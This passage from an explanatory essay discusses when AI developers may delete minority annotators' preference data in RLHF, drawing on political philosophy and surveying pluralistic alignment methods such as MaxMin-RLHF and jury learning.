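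Few annotators have this kind of authority today. Forty contractors who passed a test of agreement with OpenAI's researchers don't represent the public. But Coyne thinks annotators' proper role depends on the question, so their lack of authority doesn't entitle a developer to delete whatever preferences it likes. He assigns tone and style mainly to extension, factual accuracy and offensiveness to evidence, and political controversies to authority. Where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter, he thinks either extension or authority can be appropriate, but evidence cannot.

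The moral question with answers A and B is of this last kind. The developer can decide it and take responsibility, or let representative people decide it and accept the result. Finding that most annotators chose A doesn't show that the twenty were wrong.

Some of Coyne's assignments are debatable. He would let the public decide whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer, even though he accepts that the question has a factual answer. A majority may have a say in which subjects a model discusses, but it is less clear that a majority should be able to make a model withhold a plain fact from someone who asks.

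Because annotators' roles vary by question, Coyne recommends separate pipelines for separate qualities, each with its own annotators, instructions and merging rule. A developer could then freely delete a choice about tone but treat the same person's choice about a political controversy as a vote. If the developer instead builds one dataset by asking only which response is better, nobody can look up which role applied to a flagged comparison.

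### Claiming one role and using another

Developers often mix the roles. Coyne considers extension and authority flatly inconsistent. A developer who selects annotators for agreement, trains them on worked examples and overrules them when they deviate has removed the independence that authority requires. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because annotators can't follow both the developer's opinion and the truth when these differ. The exception is a developer who wants the model to be accurate, or to match what a community thinks. Evidence and authority can be combined, as in a jury. People have reason to accept a verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because the court picked the jurors at random.

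Vague instructions can mix the roles unintentionally. OpenAI asked annotators to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but didn't say whether to apply the company's idea of harm, their community's or their own. Coyne expects annotators in this position to answer different questions. Some of the twenty might have chosen B only because they thought the developer wanted it. Deleting their comparisons would correct a misunderstanding, but the records don't distinguish them from the comparisons of annotators who preferred B themselves, whose views would be lost if those were deleted too.

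A more serious problem arises when a developer tells the public that annotators supplied evidence or exercised authority, but keeps the control that goes with extension. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering", adapting a term from earlier work on "agency laundering". The annotators then appear partly responsible for harmful answers, although the developer kept most of the responsibility.

Deleting data makes this easy. After removing the twenty, a developer could truthfully report that every remaining comparison on the question favored A. Readers would conclude that people agreed, although one in five had disagreed and the developer had overruled them.

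Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, describe a consultation that gave participants little power. Researchers asked about 1,000 Americans which principles should guide Anthropic's models. The public's principles overlapped little with Anthropic's own, yet the company adopted only one of the public's principles in its next models. Peter and Devlin also warn of "participation-washing", where a show of inclusion hides how little influence participants have. But Anthropic itself acknowledged the low overlap, so this looks more like weak consultation than participation-washing. It would be participation-washing if the company presented its models' values as the public's.

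### Which preferences deserve to count

Even a developer who treats annotators as representatives may think that some preferences shouldn't count. Philosophers have long debated a similar problem in utilitarianism. If a good policy is one that satisfies people's preferences, a sadist's wish to hurt someone seems to count in favor of letting him do it.

In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, the economist John Harsanyi replaced people's actual preferences with their "true" ones, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were calm. He then excluded antisocial preferences, in particular sadism, envy, resentment and malice. The malicious person still belongs to the moral community, "but not with his whole personality". Harsanyi argued that our duties to others rest on goodwill and sympathy, and that goodwill toward one person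 can't oblige us to help that person hurt another out of malice.

Harsanyi's first correction would let a developer remove slips and choices based on false information. But a developer could abuse it by claiming that the twenty would surely prefer A if they thought harder. The natural check is to give them the facts and ask again. The second correction wouldn't remove most minority views, but Harsanyi admitted that nobody had found a clear criterion for telling legitimate from illegitimate interests.

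The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which concern one's own goods and opportunities, from external preferences, which concern what other people get (Chang, 2000, *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*). A white applicant to a segregated law school might favor segregation because it improves his chances (a personal preference) or because he despises Black people (an external one). Dworkin would ignore external preferences. He argued that counting them is a form of double counting, because a person's success would then depend on how much others like or respect them as well as on what others need.

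The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart replied that leaving out someone's external preferences looks more like undercounting. Chang agrees that the charge of double counting assumes what it is meant to prove, but he adopts the distinction on other grounds. He also points out that excluding every preference based on a political or moral theory would exclude egalitarian preferences along with racist ones.

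The distinction works badly for annotators. Most of them judge answers to questions that someone else will ask, so nearly all their choices are about what other people get. A developer who applied Dworkin's rule literally would have to delete the choices of the eighty as well as those of the twenty. The rule suits PRISM better, because PRISM's participants rated answers in their own conversations.

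These filters were also meant to protect minorities. In an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, which Chang discusses, a prejudiced majority finds the mere presence of a small minority disagreeable, and a utilitarian calculation might favor removing the minority. The objectionable preference is the majority's. A developer therefore can't tell whether a preference should count from how many annotators hold it, and applying a filter only to the preferences at the top of an influence ranking will mostly test those of dissenters.

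Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, distinguishes filters on what goes into a collective decision from filters on what comes out. Deleting an annotator's comparison from the training data is an input filter, while a rule that the model must never mock someone's disability, whatever annotators prefer, is an output filter. Goodin favors input filters because a government that counts a degrading preference disrespects the people it degrades, even if the government never acts on it.

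*Laundering preferences* offers five grounds for leaving a preference out:

- The person's choice doesn't reflect what they really prefer, perhaps because they lacked information.
- People agree to give up their meddlesome preferences on condition that others do the same.
- The person wishes they didn't have the preference.
- The preference conflicts with a deeper commitment of theirs, even if they don't admit it.
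- Counting the preference would contradict the reason for counting preferences at all, such as respect for people.

The first four depend in some way on what the person wants or would agree to, so a developer can't normally establish them from a comparison. The fifth doesn't depend on the person, but it covers only preferences that deny others respect.

Someone has to apply these filters by deciding whether a choice was malicious, concerned other people, or conflicts with the annotator's deeper commitments. Goodin gives this job to policy-makers, who must later answer to voters. That might be acceptable in a democracy, but users can't vote out a developer, and they can't complain about a deletion they never hear of. The developer also isn't impartial, since it decided that B was unwanted before it looked at anyone's reasons.

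### People whom an answer could harm

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) argue in *When the Majority is Wrong* that if a statement may demean a group, the group's members are usually well placed to say whether it is harmful. They are better judges of this than the developer because the statement would affect them most, and they probably know most about such harms from experience.

A majority vote can easily hide a small group's views. Suppose each text has five raters, as in the data that Fleisig and colleagues used, and the developer assigns them at random from a pool in which the group makes up 10%. Then 59% of texts have no rater from the group, and the group's members form a majority for fewer than 1%. An influence search could make this worse, because the group's few ratings would look like outliers.

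Fleisig and colleagues tried to recover the missing views by predicting them. Their system identified the group a text targeted and estimated how members of that group would rate the text. Adding annotators' demographics and their answers to a short survey about online content cut the average error in predicting individual ratings from 0.88 to 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 4. The survey alone helped as much as the demographics alone, which is useful where asking about religion or sexuality would be intrusive. An error of 0.69 is still large on that scale, so a developer would do better to ask members of the group than to rely on a prediction.

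Their argument supports trusting a group's members only about harm to them, and members may disagree with each other about that too. But it does give a reason to trust outliers, who are usually treated with suspicion. If the twenty chose B because A demeans people like them, their choices are probably the best evidence in the dataset about that harm.

Even on questions where nobody has special knowledge, losing can become unfair if the same people always lose. Coyne notes that people often accept majority rule because they expect to be in the majority on other issues, and that some philosophers doubt this expectation justifies majority rule. Suppose a hundred annotators vote on ten questions, and each vote splits 80–20. If the dissenters change so that everyone dissents twice, each annotator wins eight votes. If the same twenty always dissent, they win none and the other eighty win all ten.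 Both cases average eight wins per person, so the average doesn't show whether the same people always lose.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that many prominent developers train on majority votes. (This is not the Halpern who worked on the definition of causes.) The second group of twenty could then lose every time. Fitting a reward model to everyone's choices, which works like a Borda count, may help a minority willing to accept a compromise, but not one whose preferred answer others strongly dislike.

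Before deleting preferences, a developer should therefore check how often the affected annotators got their way on other questions. Overriding a group on one more question is worse if it has already lost on ten than if it usually wins. Coyne suggests that evidence and authority may be reasons to give extra weight to a group that has often lost, while extension is not.

### Four cases

The table shows what each role implies for four kinds of comparison that a search might flag. The entries for the evidence role assume that the developer wants to know what people prefer.

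| May the developer delete it? | Extension | Evidence | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random clicking | yes | yes | yes |
| Coordinated manipulation | yes | yes, if the choices aren't independent and sincere | yes, as fraud |
| Preference for demeaning a third party | yes | no, but the developer need not act on it | only under a limit set in advance |
| Sincere religious or cultural view | yes | no | no |

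**Random clicking.** Removing random clicks overrides no one's preference, but a developer can still remove too much. Suppose ninety annotators answer sincerely, 72 for A and 18 for B, and ten click at random, five for each. B's share is then 23%, compared with 20% among the sincere annotators. Removing everything the ten clickers did restores the 20%. Removing only their five choices of B, which an influence search would flag, lowers B's share to 19%. The error is small here, but it always understates support for the answer whose clicks are removed. The developer should therefore judge each annotator's record as a whole and delete all or none of it.

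Annotators who click at random are harder to identify. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, warn that people often answer survey questions without having an opinion, and they recommend checking whether annotators answer equivalent questions consistently. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority judgment of whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They also found that the inconsistency leaned in a particular direction, which random clicking would not produce.

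So a consistency filter can change what the model learns about harm, and it may remove annotators who were making an effort. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish annotators with no opinion, whose answers a developer should exclude or give less weight, from those who form an opinion on the spot, whose answers carry some information. It is sensible to test consistency on easy questions, so that annotators don't fail because they found a moral question difficult.

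**Coordinated manipulation.** *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists manipulation of feedback as a main theme in treating alignment as collective choice. Suppose one person runs twenty accounts and chooses B with each. Whether the developer treats annotators as witnesses or as voters, this is only one person, so the developer should keep at most one of the twenty choices. If there are also eighty choices of A, keeping one choice of B reduces B's share from 20% to 1.2% without denying any sincere view its due weight.

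If a company bribed twenty real people to choose B, the developer should delete their choices. Some of them may have preferred B anyway, so the developer could ask them again without the bribe. But coordination alone isn't manipulation. Twenty members of a congregation, trade union or political party may discuss a question and sincerely reach the same answer. To justify deletion, a developer needs evidence of false identities, payments or insincere answers.

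**Demeaning a third party.** Suppose a user asks for a joke to welcome a foreign colleague, and an annotator prefers the one that mocks the colleague's accent. Harsanyi's filter would exclude this preference if the annotator acted from malice, but they might just have found the joke better written. The joke's effect on the colleague is a firmer basis for deciding whether to remove the preference, and a developer following Fleisig and colleagues' argument could ask people with such accents to judge that effect.

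If the annotators are evidence of what people find funny, deleting their choice falsifies that evidence. The developer can keep the finding and still refuse to act on it, by adopting a rule against jokes that demean people. If the annotators are instead treated as having authority, such a rule limits what they may decide, as a constitution limits a legislature. Coyne accepts that annotators' discretion can be limited. But the developer should set the limit before seeing the votes, and it must hold even if eighty of the hundred annotators prefer the joke.

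Whether the developer should also delete the comparison depends on what the reward model learned from it. A rule against certain jokes won't catch a mildly contemptuous tone in answers about immigration law. If many such comparisons have trained the reward model to score contemptuous answers higher, Goodin's case for filtering the input is strong.

**A sincere religious or cultural view.** Suppose a user asks whether to move an aging father into a care home. Answer A says that a good home can be the right choice for everyone. Answer B says that children should care for their parents themselves if they possibly can. The twenty annotators choose B out of religious conviction or because of how they grew up. Their choices are consistent and independent, and they bear no malice.

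The twenty's preference is external in Dworkin's sense because it concerns what other families hear, but so is the eighty's. Goodin's idea of mutual restraint might justify asking both groups to stop trying to influence other people's families. The developer would then remove both groups' choices or neither. None of the filters supports removing only the twenty's choices.

A developer may remove some views even if the annotators hold them sincerely. If B told the user to refuse medical treatment for his father, the developer could exclude it under a rule against dangerous advice, however devout the annotators were. Under extension, the developer may still choose A, but it should then describe the deletion as its own decision, not as the removal of errors.

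### The developer's claim and the users'

Developers have a good case for making such decisions, because they hire annotators to do a job and typically don't promise them a say. Coyne adds that a company has a reputation to protect, and perhaps an interest in free speech, when its model talks to users. He thinks this supports extension fairly strongly for style and helpfulness, and slightly elsewhere.

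Coyne also argues that the developer should be accountable if a model gives someone dangerous advice, and that treating annotators as authorities spreads the responsibility until perhaps nobody bears it. This is a strong reason for letting the developer make the final decision about dangerous answers. But the argument works only if people can find out what the developer decided, so it doesn't support deletions that nobody outside the company knows about.

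The usual reply is that users have to live with the result. Coyne warns that extension risks elitism and paternalism because it leaves decisions that affect many people to a few designers. Peter and Devlin add that other companies build products on the same models, so one developer's decision about which views to suppress affects those products too. Someone who talks to an insurer's chatbot may not know which model it runs on and can't easily switch to another.

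On this reply, the claim belongs to users, and only indirectly to annotators. A developer who promised the twenty annotators nothing does them no great personal wrong by ignoring their choices, but users who share their view have grounds for complaint. If only 5% of users prefer B, a pool in which 20% of annotators do gives B too much weight, and fairness to users would mean reducing its share. The developer would need a proper survey of users to know that, since an influence score doesn't measure how many of them hold a view.

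The balance between the two claims depends on the question. Few people would mind if a developer made its model less chatty against the wishes of a fifth of its annotators. But the developer has no special knowledge about the care of elderly parents, and its users disagree deeply about it, so its ownership of the model is a weaker reason to impose one answer.

### When annotators ask to withdraw

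An annotator who wants their own data removed has a separate claim, which doesn't depend on whether the preference was sincere, reasonable or popular. *Ready2Unlearn* (2025) notes that Californian and European law support such requests for personal data. Those laws may not cover a comparison that nobody can link to a person. But the moral case for honoring a request is similar, and a developer could promise in the annotators' contracts to honor them.

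Withdrawals can still reduce a minority's share. If ten of B's twenty annotators leave, B's share falls from 20% to 11%, just as it would if the developer had deleted their choices. If forty of the other eighty leave instead, B's share rises to 33%.

Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, point out that real deletion requests depend on people's wishes, characteristics and social circles, so they aren't random. They study requests that depend on each other, either because people react to how earlier deletions changed the model or because they coordinate, as when a guild of novelists votes to withdraw all their books. They prove that in a simple setting both reacting and coordinating can increase the damage that requesters do to a model's accuracy. In their experiments on image classifiers, requests chosen for their effect did clearly more damage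 than random ones. They assume that requesters want to do as much damage as possible, so ordinary withdrawals would probably have smaller effects.

Coordinated withdrawal is a known form of protest that researchers call a data strike. It works for the novelists because the company wants their books. It could backfire for the twenty, because they would be withdrawing their own votes on the contested question and giving the developer a model that never outputs B. They would have leverage only if the developer badly needed their other comparisons.

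The developer should honor these deletion requests even if they leave a view without support in the data, because users who prefer B have no right to another person's data. But the developer shouldn't treat B's smaller share of the data as a sign that fewer people prefer B, and it can recruit new annotators. It also shouldn't cite privacy to explain deletions that nobody requested.

The timing of deletion requests matters too. Cianfarani and Cohen imagine a company that accepts requests only until it publishes a model's weights. Bob sees no problem with the trial version, so he doesn't ask for deletion. Other people's deletions then change the model, and the published version reveals his personal information when it is too late for him to ask. An annotator could similarly find that other people's withdrawals had changed a published model's answers to a question the annotator cares about.

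### What secrecy adds

It can be wrong to delete a preference without recording or announcing it, even when the deletion itself is defensible. Harsanyi's account of moral rules helps explain why. He held that when we assess a rule, we must assume everybody would know it. A rule that allowed people to break promises whenever doing so did slightly more good would fail, because nobody who knew the rule could rely on a promise.

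If annotators knew that a developer deletes sincere choices it dislikes, many more of them would stop reporting what they prefer and start guessing what the developer wants. A developer who uses their choices as evidence would ruin that evidence by announcing the rule, so it can benefit from the rule only by hiding it. In contrast, a developer can safely announce that it deletes the work of people who click at random, and doing so would probably make annotators more careful.

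Under extension, announcing the rule does no such damage, since annotators are supposed to guess what the developer wants. A developer may still have commercial reasons not to announce it, or want to avoid a public argument about B. But if it doesn't disclose its control, it can't also take credit for having listened to people.

Secrecy also removes the check that Goodin relied on. He would let policy-makers override people's preferences partly because the public can judge the policy-makers afterward, but the public can't judge a deletion it doesn't know about. Users would find it hard to discover the deletion themselves, because someone who gets answer A can't tell whether every annotator preferred it or the developer removed the preferences of those who didn't.

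Xu and colleagues urge developers to release each annotator's preferences, and warn that an opaque choice of annotators can amplify bias in the model. The same concern applies when a developer later removes preferences. A useful record would give the reason for each batch of deletions, who chose the target set, and how many comparisons and annotators were affected. It would also give the share of B answers before and after the deletion, because the size of a deletion poorly predicts its effect.

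The developer can leave some details out of its announcements about what it removed. It must not keep personal data that an annotator has asked it to erase, though it can report the number of such requests. It can announce that it removed fake accounts without explaining how it caught them. For misclicks, a yearly total would be enough. Removing a sincere view calls for more explanation, but the announcement could still be short: "A fifth of our annotators thought the model should tell people to care for their parents at home, and we decided that it should not."

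## Ways to correct an output and keep the minority's preferences

A developer that thinks its model gives answer B too often, or in the wrong way, can correct this without deleting the twenty annotators' comparisons. It can train a model that handles both views, an approach researchers call pluralistic alignment. It can also keep the comparisons and change something else, such as the annotators' instructions.

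### Three forms of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three kinds of pluralistic model. An Overton pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. (The Overton window is the range of opinions a society finds acceptable at a given time.) A steerably pluralistic model answers from a particular viewpoint on request. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population would.

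On the care home question, eighty annotators prefer answer A and twenty prefer answer B, the answer that children should care for their parents themselves.

| Form | What the model does | How often users who prefer B get it |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | explains both A and B | always, alongside A |
| Steerable | gives B to users who ask for that viewpoint | whenever they ask |
| Distributional | gives A to 80% of users and B to 20% | 20% of the time |

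In our example, ordinary training at β = 1 produces the distributional model. Steerability does not determine what to tell a user who states no viewpoint. All three forms depend on data from people like the twenty. If the developer deletes their comparisons, it loses evidence that B is a reasonable answer, examples of good B answers, and its estimate of how common the view is.

Each form has its own risks. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" agree with it. Someone has to decide how large a group must be to count, and a low threshold can make a weak view look as well supported as a strong one. A steerable model may turn a broad label such as "religious" into a stereotype. A distributional model repeats harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity.

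Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of work up to October 2026, also ask whose preferences define success. A model that gives B to 20% of users matches the hundred annotators, but not a country where 60% of people prefer B. A model can also match a population's overall preferences while misrepresenting every group in it. In an example from the survey, one group chooses an option 80% of the time and an equally large group chooses it 20% of the time, but the model reverses the two rates. The overall share is 50% for both the people and the model, so comparing only the overall shares doesn't reveal the error.

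Most research so far concerns the steerable and distributional forms. Wu and Bodhwani sorted 29 papers by form and by reference population, which gave 38 entries because they counted some papers more than once. Only four entries were about Overton pluralism, and none of those measured which viewpoints a particular country or group considers reasonable.

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) describes one of the four. The researchers rewarded small models mainly for coverage (the share of a list of reference viewpoints that a response includes) and uniqueness (the share of the response's viewpoints that are distinct). If the list has five viewpoints and a response gives four, two of which are the same, it can score 3/5 for coverage and 3/4 for uniqueness. A viewpoint earns the same credit whether 20% or 80% of people hold it, so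 the majority can't outvote B. After training, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 46.7 for coverage, compared with 27.2 when the researchers just asked the untrained version for several perspectives.

The list of viewpoints is the weak point. A language model wrote the viewpoints, people reviewed them, and Fu and colleagues used a language model again to bring every list up to at least five. B therefore counts only if a model generated it, and a question on which people hold only two views still gets at least five. The two main rewards don't discourage invented viewpoints, because adding a distinct viewpoint that nobody holds lowers neither coverage nor uniqueness. Wu and Bodhwani recommend also measuring validity, the share of a model's viewpoints that people support.

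Some loss of pluralism comes from the training method, whatever the annotators chose. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, found that current ways of training models to follow instructions make them harder to steer, worse at matching a population's range of answers, and prone to repeating one answer where many are valid. His alternative, Spectrum Tuning, trains a model on more than 40 datasets in which it must infer from context what range of answers to give. This improved both instruction-following and several kinds of pluralism. A developer whose model has stopped giving B should check the training method before concluding that the data lack support for B.

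### Choosing a jury

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built an early system for classifying online comments as toxic or not that makes explicit whose judgments count. The system first learns how each annotator labels comments. The operator then specifies a jury's makeup, for example six men and six women. For each new comment, the system draws annotators who fit that makeup, predicts how each would label the comment, and combines the predictions. It repeats this with many juries and takes the median result.

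Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. Compared with the original dataset, the juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications. The system predicted individual jurors' labels better than a standard classifier did, with an average error of 0.62 instead of 1.05.

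A jury still returns a single verdict. If we draw twelve jurors at random from the hundred annotators, supporters of B form a majority less than 1% of the time, so the twenty who support B gain influence only if someone gives them extra seats. The system can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision. On a jury with ten supporters of A and two of B, five supporters of A would have to be replaced by supporters of B. A developer can use this to see how much a result depends on who was asked, without singling anyone out as the cause.

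Modelling individuals is difficult when they have given few labels. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues, 2023) tested a model with a separate output layer for each annotator on tweets labelled for offensiveness. The model's F1 score for predicting the annotators' own labels was 61.9 (higher is better), compared with 66.8 for a model trained only on majority labels. The paper's own method, which shares one output layer and adds a list of learned numbers for each annotator, scored 69.7. People who give few labels are therefore easier to represent if the model can also use what it has learned about others.

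### Improving the result for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply a similar idea to language models, but replace the human choice of jurors with a fixed principle. They train a separate reward model $r_u$ for each group $u$ of annotators, then tune the language model to help whichever group is worst off:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

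The developer needs to know how many groups there are, but doesn't need to identify them in advance. The algorithm assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each reward model on its own annotators, and repeats until the assignments stop changing.

Suppose the eighty annotators who prefer A and the twenty who prefer B each gain one point from their preferred answer and nothing from the other. If the model gives A with probability $p$, the first group's average reward is $p$ and the second's is $1-p$. MaxMin protects the minority by maximizing the smaller of these averages, which is largest when $p$ is one half, so the model gives B half the time. Because MaxMin ignores group size, the model would do this even if only two annotators preferred B. Among users divided 80–20, the share who get the answer they prefer falls from 68% to 50%.

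MaxMin looks better when one response can satisfy everyone. In an experiment with film reviews, 80% of the comparisons favored positive reviews and 20% favored short ones. Ordinary training produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin produced positive, short ones. No answer to the care home question can fully endorse both A and B, but one that explains both might satisfy many people on each side.

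Chakraborty and colleagues also show that a single reward model becomes much less accurate at predicting a group's preferences when that group is a minority. The model predicted 70% of the second group's choices in new comparisons when the two groups were the same size, but only 42%, which is worse than guessing, when the first group was ten times larger.

In a larger experiment, GPT-4 simulated the annotators and judged the results. Judging by one group's preferences, it preferred the MaxMin model's answers to the original model's 60% of the time. The figure was 45% for a single reward model trained on data in which that group was outnumbered ten to one. But the researchers apparently trained MaxMin's reward models on groups of equal size, so the fairer comparison is with a single reward model trained on equal groups, which scored 52%. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference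 Averaging* (2026) also concludes that averaging disadvantages minorities, and that keeping their preferences separate during reward training is a promising alternative. Its experiments used controlled data and a fixed way of grouping people.

In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) found that MaxMin works poorly when the minority makes up less than about 20% of the data, because the minority's reward model has too little to learn from. In their version, all groups share a layer that learns from everyone's comparisons, and each group has only a few weights of its own. They tested it on film reviews and on maths problems, where the simulated minority mostly wanted solutions that use guiding questions. The table shows how well the models satisfied the minority. A model trained on the true preferences scored 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on maths.

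| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing clearly helped the smallest minorities, but on maths it did slightly worse than MaxMin once the minority reached 15%. A larger group may have enough data to train its reward model alone, and the other groups' preferences can then skew that model. MaxMin's maths scores also fall and then rise as the minority grows, so some of the differences may be chance variation between training runs.

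MaxMin has to compare rewards between groups to find the worst-off one, but a group's preference comparisons determine only the differences between its rewards. Adding 5 points to every score in one group's reward model doesn't change how well the model predicts that group's choices, but it makes the group look better off, so MaxMin may stop optimizing for it. Mukherjee and colleagues address this by restricting the form of the reward models.

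Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, instead minimise the largest regret. A group's regret is the reward it loses compared with $\pi_u^*$, a model trained only for that group:

$$R_u(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_u^*}[r_u] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_u]$$

Any constant added to $r_u$ appears in both terms and cancels. This method reduced the largest regret from 3.18 under ordinary DPO to 1.73 on survey answers from four countries, and from 4.14 to 3.44 on a personality dataset.

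Minimizing the largest regret still gives more influence to people who choose more consistently. Suppose the eighty favor A by a reward gap of 1, so they choose it 73% of the time, while the twenty favor B by a gap of 3 and choose it 95% of the time. If we ignore the penalty for departing from the reference model, the model minimizes the larger of the two groups' regrets by giving B to 75% of users. That may be fair if consistency shows how much people care, but consistency may only show that B's supporters found the question easier.

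### Groups that two-way comparisons can't reveal

These methods depend on grouping people who have similar preferences, and the usual kind of data may make that impossible. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one choice between two responses, no amount of data is enough to reliably identify the types of people in the pool. In their proof, half the people have one set of tastes and the other half have exactly the opposite, so the choices on every pair of responses split 50–50, just as they would if nobody had any preference.

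The same problem can hide the twenty. On any pair with a reward gap of $g$, eighty people with one set of tastes and twenty with the opposite tastes choose the first response with probability

$$0.8\,\sigma(g) + 0.2\,\sigma(-g) = 0.2 + 0.6\,\sigma(g) = 0.6\,\sigma(g) + 0.4 \times 0.5$$

The last expression describes sixty people with the first set of tastes and forty who choose at random. So the choices of B might come from twenty people who firmly prefer it or from forty who don't care, and the developer can't find out which by collecting single comparisons from more people.

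Offering a third response can distinguish a minority camp from people choosing at random. Suppose each camp prefers its own answer to a middle answer, C, by a gap of 3, and prefers C to the other camp's answer by the same gap. Then 5% of people choose C if there are two camps, but 16% do if sixty people support A and forty choose at random. Chidambaram and colleagues show that, for reward models of a simple linear form and sufficiently varied responses, one choice among three per person is enough to recover the mix of preferences.

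The gain was modest in practice. The experiment simulated three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and each simulated person made one choice. The method predicted the opposite personalities' choices 52% and 55% of the time when there were two options, and 58% of the time for both when there were three. Training on the true personality labels gave 76% and 77% accuracy.

The other solution is to collect many varied comparisons from each person and record who made them. Developers with a few prolific annotators probably have such data already, but a detailed reward model needs a great many comparisons per person.

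Grouping people by demographics avoids the search but may put people in the wrong group. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) uses a model to infer a short description of each person's values from their earlier ratings. On all three large datasets tested, groups based on these descriptions predicted ratings better than the best single demographic trait. In one dataset, every demographic category was spread almost evenly across the four groups. In others, where a demographic trait did predict ratings, the groups largely matched that trait. According to the paper, the descriptions keep over 70% of the predictive information in the earlier ratings.

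A group may predict people's choices well without matching any real community. Wu and Bodhwani suggest checking whether the same groups appear in a new sample, whether they predict answers to new questions, and whether they predict a person's answers better than a few of that person's earlier answers would. If the twenty appear as a group only once, the developer has no good reason to treat them as a constituency or to blame them collectively.

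### What pluralism leaves to the developer

Someone still has to define and weight the groups. Suppose a developer gives each group equal weight. B gets half the answers if its supporters count as one group, but two-thirds if its religious and secular supporters count as separate groups, although nobody has changed their mind. Weighting groups by size avoids this, but it returns B to 20% and gives up the extra protection. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that methods like MaxMin make the rule for combining preferences more explicit, and that some of this work is far from settled practice.

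Some questions also need a single answer. If the twenty hold a factual misconception, MaxMin would make the model assert it half the time. A content filter must either remove a comment or leave it up, and an agent must either book a care home for someone's father or not book it. In such cases, a developer can still record the dissent or let the user decide.

Pluralistic methods can preserve unsafe preferences too. Suppose a few annotators want help with hurting people. A model that refuses leaves them with a very low reward, so MaxMin would optimize the model mainly for their preferences. The developer therefore has to decide which preferences are legitimate before protecting the worst-off group, and which viewpoints a steerable model may adopt.

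### Fixes that leave the comparisons alone

Given these costs, a simpler remedy is often better. The right one depends on what went wrong.

| Remedy | When it fits | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the instructions | annotators understood the task differently | sincere disagreement |
| Add an explicit rule | the answer is unacceptable whoever prefers it | related habits the model has learned |
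| Collect more judgments | too few comparisons cover the question | a real split in opinion |
| Reweight the annotators | the pool doesn't resemble the users | mistakes by people with large weights |
| Limit the change to some prompts | a sensible choice misleads the model elsewhere | disagreement about the original prompt |

If half of the twenty switch to A once the developer rewrites the instructions, that half had probably misunderstood the task. But an instruction to prefer answers like A would also make them switch, so the new wording should clarify the question without hinting at the answer. Gordon and colleagues expect much disagreement to remain on questions such as what counts as harassment, however clear the task is.

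The developer can publish an explicit rule and apply it to both groups. But it shouldn't use a rule to hide a preference for A, because banning B affects users the same way as deleting the twenty.

Collecting more judgments helps when the developer doesn't know how many people prefer B. If two of ten annotators chose B, the true share could plausibly be from 6% to 51%. If 40 of 200 did, the range is about 15% to 26%.

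New comparisons would also have worked for the coffee shop answer. Comparisons about interview clothes would teach the reward model to score leggings lower for interviews, while keeping the preference of the annotator who chose them for a question about casual pants. The developer could also limit the correction to interview prompts, as Liu and colleagues tried to do with a penalty on changes elsewhere. This limit wouldn't help the twenty, because their choices concern the same question on which the developer wants a different answer.

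Reweighting corrects an unrepresentative pool of annotators. Suppose a group makes up 15% of users but only five of the hundred annotators, and 90% of the group prefers B, compared with 8% of everyone else. B's expected share is then about 12% among annotators but 20% among users. Counting each of the five three times, and reducing the others' weight slightly, raises B's share in the pool to 20%. However, each mistake by one of the five also counts three times, so it would be better to recruit ten more people from the group. The weights should be based on a survey of users. A developer who instead adjusts them until B becomes rare is gradually removing the minority's preference.

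### A check before deleting anything

If none of these remedies fits, the developer should still test its diagnosis before it deletes the flagged comparisons. It can start by checking who made them. Suppose a search flags 1,000 comparisons, and one annotator supplied 4% of the dataset. If the flags were spread at random, about 40 would be on that person's comparisons, and rarely more than 55. If 400 are, then 40% of the deleted comparisons would be one person's judgments. That person may be careless, or may be the only annotator with a particular view. The developer should also check whether the flags are concentrated in any group of annotators, including inferred groups as well as demographic ones. Without records of who made each choice, it can't do either check and has no basis for claiming that it removed only errors.

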